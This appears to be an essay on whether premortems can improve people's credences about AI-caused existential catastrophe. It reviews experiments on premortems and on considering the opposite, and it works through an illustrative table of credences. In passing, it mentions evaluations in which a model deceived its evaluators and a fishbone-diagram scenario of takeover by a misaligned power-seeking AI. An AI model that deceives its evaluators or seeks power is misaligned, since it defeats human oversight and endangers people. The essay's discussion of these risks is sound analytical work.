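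Other writers have exaggerated the claim further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a medical paper, describes the finding as a 30 percent improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. A result about the number of reasons has become one about correct reasons, and then one about correct predictions. A project team can still use a longer list of reasons, because it can investigate each one. But a person wondering whether 80 percent is the right credence in catastrophe would need the method to improve accuracy, and Collins's account of the 1989 research doesn't show that it does.

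### Confidence and the quality of reasons

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included doing a premortem, listing pros and cons, and listing only cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. The study didn't test whether the plan would have worked, so the less confident students weren't necessarily closer to the truth.

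Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a plan for dealing with a security breach in a university's email system. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, working in a group made no significant difference to confidence. That is mildly encouraging for people who want to do a premortem alone, but an experiment this small would often miss a moderate difference.

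A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, gives better evidence about the reasons themselves. They put 101 experienced program managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior faculty, who judged the results blind, found that the premortem teams had listed more risks that were both creative and plausible. Those teams were also better at spotting the serious problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. There were only about 20 teams, but the panel could compare their answers with something that had really gone wrong, which nobody can do for an existential catastrophe.

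People also don't always act on the reasons they find in a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. On average, teams listed 17.8 reasons their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons concerned excessive complexity, but few teams simplified their designs.

### From a plan to a belief

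Adapting a premortem from plans to beliefs seems to require little change. *Modular interface for managing cognitive bias in experts* (2022) describes a premortem in which experts make a judgment, imagine that it has proved incorrect, and individually give reasons why. The method deliberately uses hindsight bias, the tendency to find an event more likely once one knows that it happened, to counteract overconfidence, though the two biases may not be the same size.

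A team that finds a fault in its plan can repair it, and should then feel more confident because failure has become less likely. But a skeptic who thinks of a way AI could cause a catastrophe, and then of a rebuttal, hasn't made the world any safer. The recovery in confidence that Veinott and colleagues saw would be reasonable for a plan, but for a belief it might only mean that the person had finished defending it.

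The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches Murphyjitsu, a premortem for individuals. People imagine that their plan has failed, fix the most likely cause, and repeat until failure would surprise them. That is a sensible stopping rule for a plan such as an exercise routine, but someone who applied it to a belief would keep answering objections until they felt sure again.

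Another difference from plans is that being wrong about AI risk can be good news. A planner imagines a failure and a skeptic about AI risk imagines a disaster, but a concerned person imagines things turning out better than they expected. The experiments on plans don't show whether imagining a good outcome lowers confidence as much as imagining a bad one.

### Two premortems on AI risk

Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2045. She imagines that it is 2045, that AI has gone well, and that she has to explain why she expected otherwise. Perhaps training made AI systems honest, rather than just good at looking honest. Perhaps AI spent years strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over, as Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize expect, and people used the time to fix its faults. She also looks for errors in her reasoning.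 She may have listed everything that had to go right and multiplied the probabilities as if they were unrelated, even though a society that manages one of those things will probably manage others. Most of the people she consulted may also have worked on AI safety.

A skeptic who gives the same event a 0.1 percent chance imagines that the catastrophe is under way and looks for mistakes in his estimate. He may have treated the steps between capable AI and extinction as separate obstacles, although a system able to get past one might get past them all. He may have kept relying on the rule that the world changes slowly after it had mispredicted progress on several AI benchmarks. Or he may have published a low estimate years earlier and been reluctant to raise it twentyfold.

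The imagined outcome doesn't by itself prove that either number was wrong. If 80 percent was the right credence, AI would still go well one time in five. Each person therefore has to separate a lucky or unlucky result from a flaw in the argument. If c is someone's credence, s what it would be if their main argument were sound, and t what it would be if the argument were flawed, then the chance of a flaw that their credence implies is

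f = (s − c) ÷ (s − t).

The values of s and t in this table are only illustrations.

| | Concerned researcher | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 80% | 0.1% |
| If the main argument is sound | 95% | 0.01% |
| If it is flawed | 20% | 10% |
| Implied chance of a flaw | 20% | 0.9% |
| Chance of a flaw once the imagined outcome has happened | 80% | 90% |
| Credence if the premortem doubles the implied chance of a flaw | 65% | 0.19% |

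On these figures, both would be right to blame their argument more than luck if the imagined outcome came true. The table also shows that the skeptic's estimate requires him to be more than 99 percent sure his argument is sound. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025, and it happened, so he might ask how often arguments like his fail. The researcher's estimate allows a 20 percent chance of a flaw, and the researcher might ask whether that is enough for a long theoretical argument about something that has never happened.

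Doubling the chance of a flaw roughly halves her odds of catastrophe and doubles his, so the ratio between their odds falls from about 4,000 to about 1,000. They could both take the exercise seriously and still disagree enormously. The premortem also gives them no reason to double the chance rather than raise it by a tenth or multiply it by ten. Someone who wants to keep their estimate can write an excellent list of reasons and then decide that each one is negligible.

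Someone without any motive might also change their credence too much after a premortem. Explaining how an event could happen tends to make it seem likelier, so a person whose credence was right to begin with may end up with a worse one. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt that asks a language model to imagine that the consensus forecast was badly wrong because it was too high, and then because it was too low. The researcher could also imagine a catastrophe so predictable that 80 percent was too low. The skeptic would find it harder to imagine that his estimate was too high, because he has almost no room below 0.1 percent, and a world where the right number was zero would look just like the one he expects.

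### Blaming luck

The experiments closest to a premortem on a belief are about sports. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. In the two largest studies, people made paid predictions about basketball playoffs or fantasy football, a game scored on real players' performances. Some then imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it, while others imagined a good result or an unspecified one. The remaining studies used health goals and word puzzles, and some comparison groups did no imagination exercise.

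The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and less likely to blame their own skill or effort. Some of that blame is fair, since an injury can decide a basketball game. But people who had imagined success were more willing to credit themselves. Gandhi found no difference between the groups in whether they took steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or changing a prediction.

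If people treat AI forecasts in the same way, the researcher will write that humanity got lucky, the skeptic will write that nobody could have seen it coming, and neither will write "I wanted it to be true". Christiano came closer to admitting a motive when he said that a desire for consistency had affected his Olympiad forecast. Someone doing a premortem could require half of the reasons to be about their own thinking. This would put such reasons on the list, though they would still come from introspection, with its usual limits.

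### Considering the opposite

*Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* treats the premortem as a variant of an older technique, thinking of reasons why one's first answer might be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a form of this technique in 1984 on students with firm views about capital punishment. The students read about one study suggesting that executions deter murder and another suggesting that they don't. The researchers told some students only to be fair and unbiased, and these students still preferred the study that supported their view. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result, and in this group the bias largely disappeared.

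A skeptic who dismisses a test in which a model deceived its evaluators, on the grounds that the setup was artificial, can ask whether he would have raised that objection if the model had been honest. A concerned reader who dismisses an honest result because the model knew it was being tested can ask whether she would have raised that objection to a deceptive one. Answering no doesn't prove bias, because a person with a strong prior is entitled to trust a surprising result less. But the question can help people notice when they apply an objection to a method only to unwelcome results.

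*Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that Hirt and Markman found similar benefits from considering any alternative outcome, so people may not need to imagine the exact opposite of what they expect. Someone worried about AI risk could imagine AI progress stalling for thirty years, rather than powerful AI arriving and being safe. But the review found only limited evidence that considering alternatives improves doctors' reasoning.

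The technique could even backfire. A person who struggles to think of a tenth reason for doubt may conclude that the original belief was right. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* describes an experiment designed partly to test for this, in which students had to produce many alternative diagnoses, fewer, or none. The reflection made no difference to their accuracy. Skeptics and concerned researchers may find it more useful to examine two or three reasons properly than to make a long list.

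### Premortems in the AI debate

People who write about AI risk often imagine failures, but usually not failures of their own beliefs. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence work backward from an accident using a fishbone diagram. The accident, for example "takeover by a misaligned power-seeking AI", goes at the head, and possible causes branch off the spine in categories, which might include the process for evaluating models and the researchers who carry it out. The paper warns that the method depends on the choice of categories. A company that leaves out its own commercial pressures will probably overlook them as a cause.

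Such a diagram can help a company prevent a takeover without anyone deciding how likely one is. It resembles a premortem on a belief only for someone who doesn't expect a takeover. Someone who already thinks a takeover is 80 percent likely is just restating their view when they explain how it happened.

The same goes for scenarios written for other people to read. Writing the extinction ending of *AI 2027* may have exposed gaps in its writers' argument, but it didn't require them to suppose that the argument was wrong. The ending in which humanity keeps control comes closer to requiring that, though it has most of the same rapid timetable. To test his belief about speed, Kokotajlo would have to imagine a year such as 2040 in which AI still can't replace programmers, and explain why. A skeptic could learn more from the extinction ending by supposing it had happened and asking which of his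 own assumptions were wrong.

Nobody on either side appears to have published a full premortem on their own credence in existential catastrophe. Anyone who tries one could ask an opponent to write part of it. A concerned researcher would give her argument to a skeptic, who would write the part explaining why it failed, and she would do the same for him. Each would then face reasons chosen by someone with no wish to protect the belief, although each would still decide how much weight to give them.
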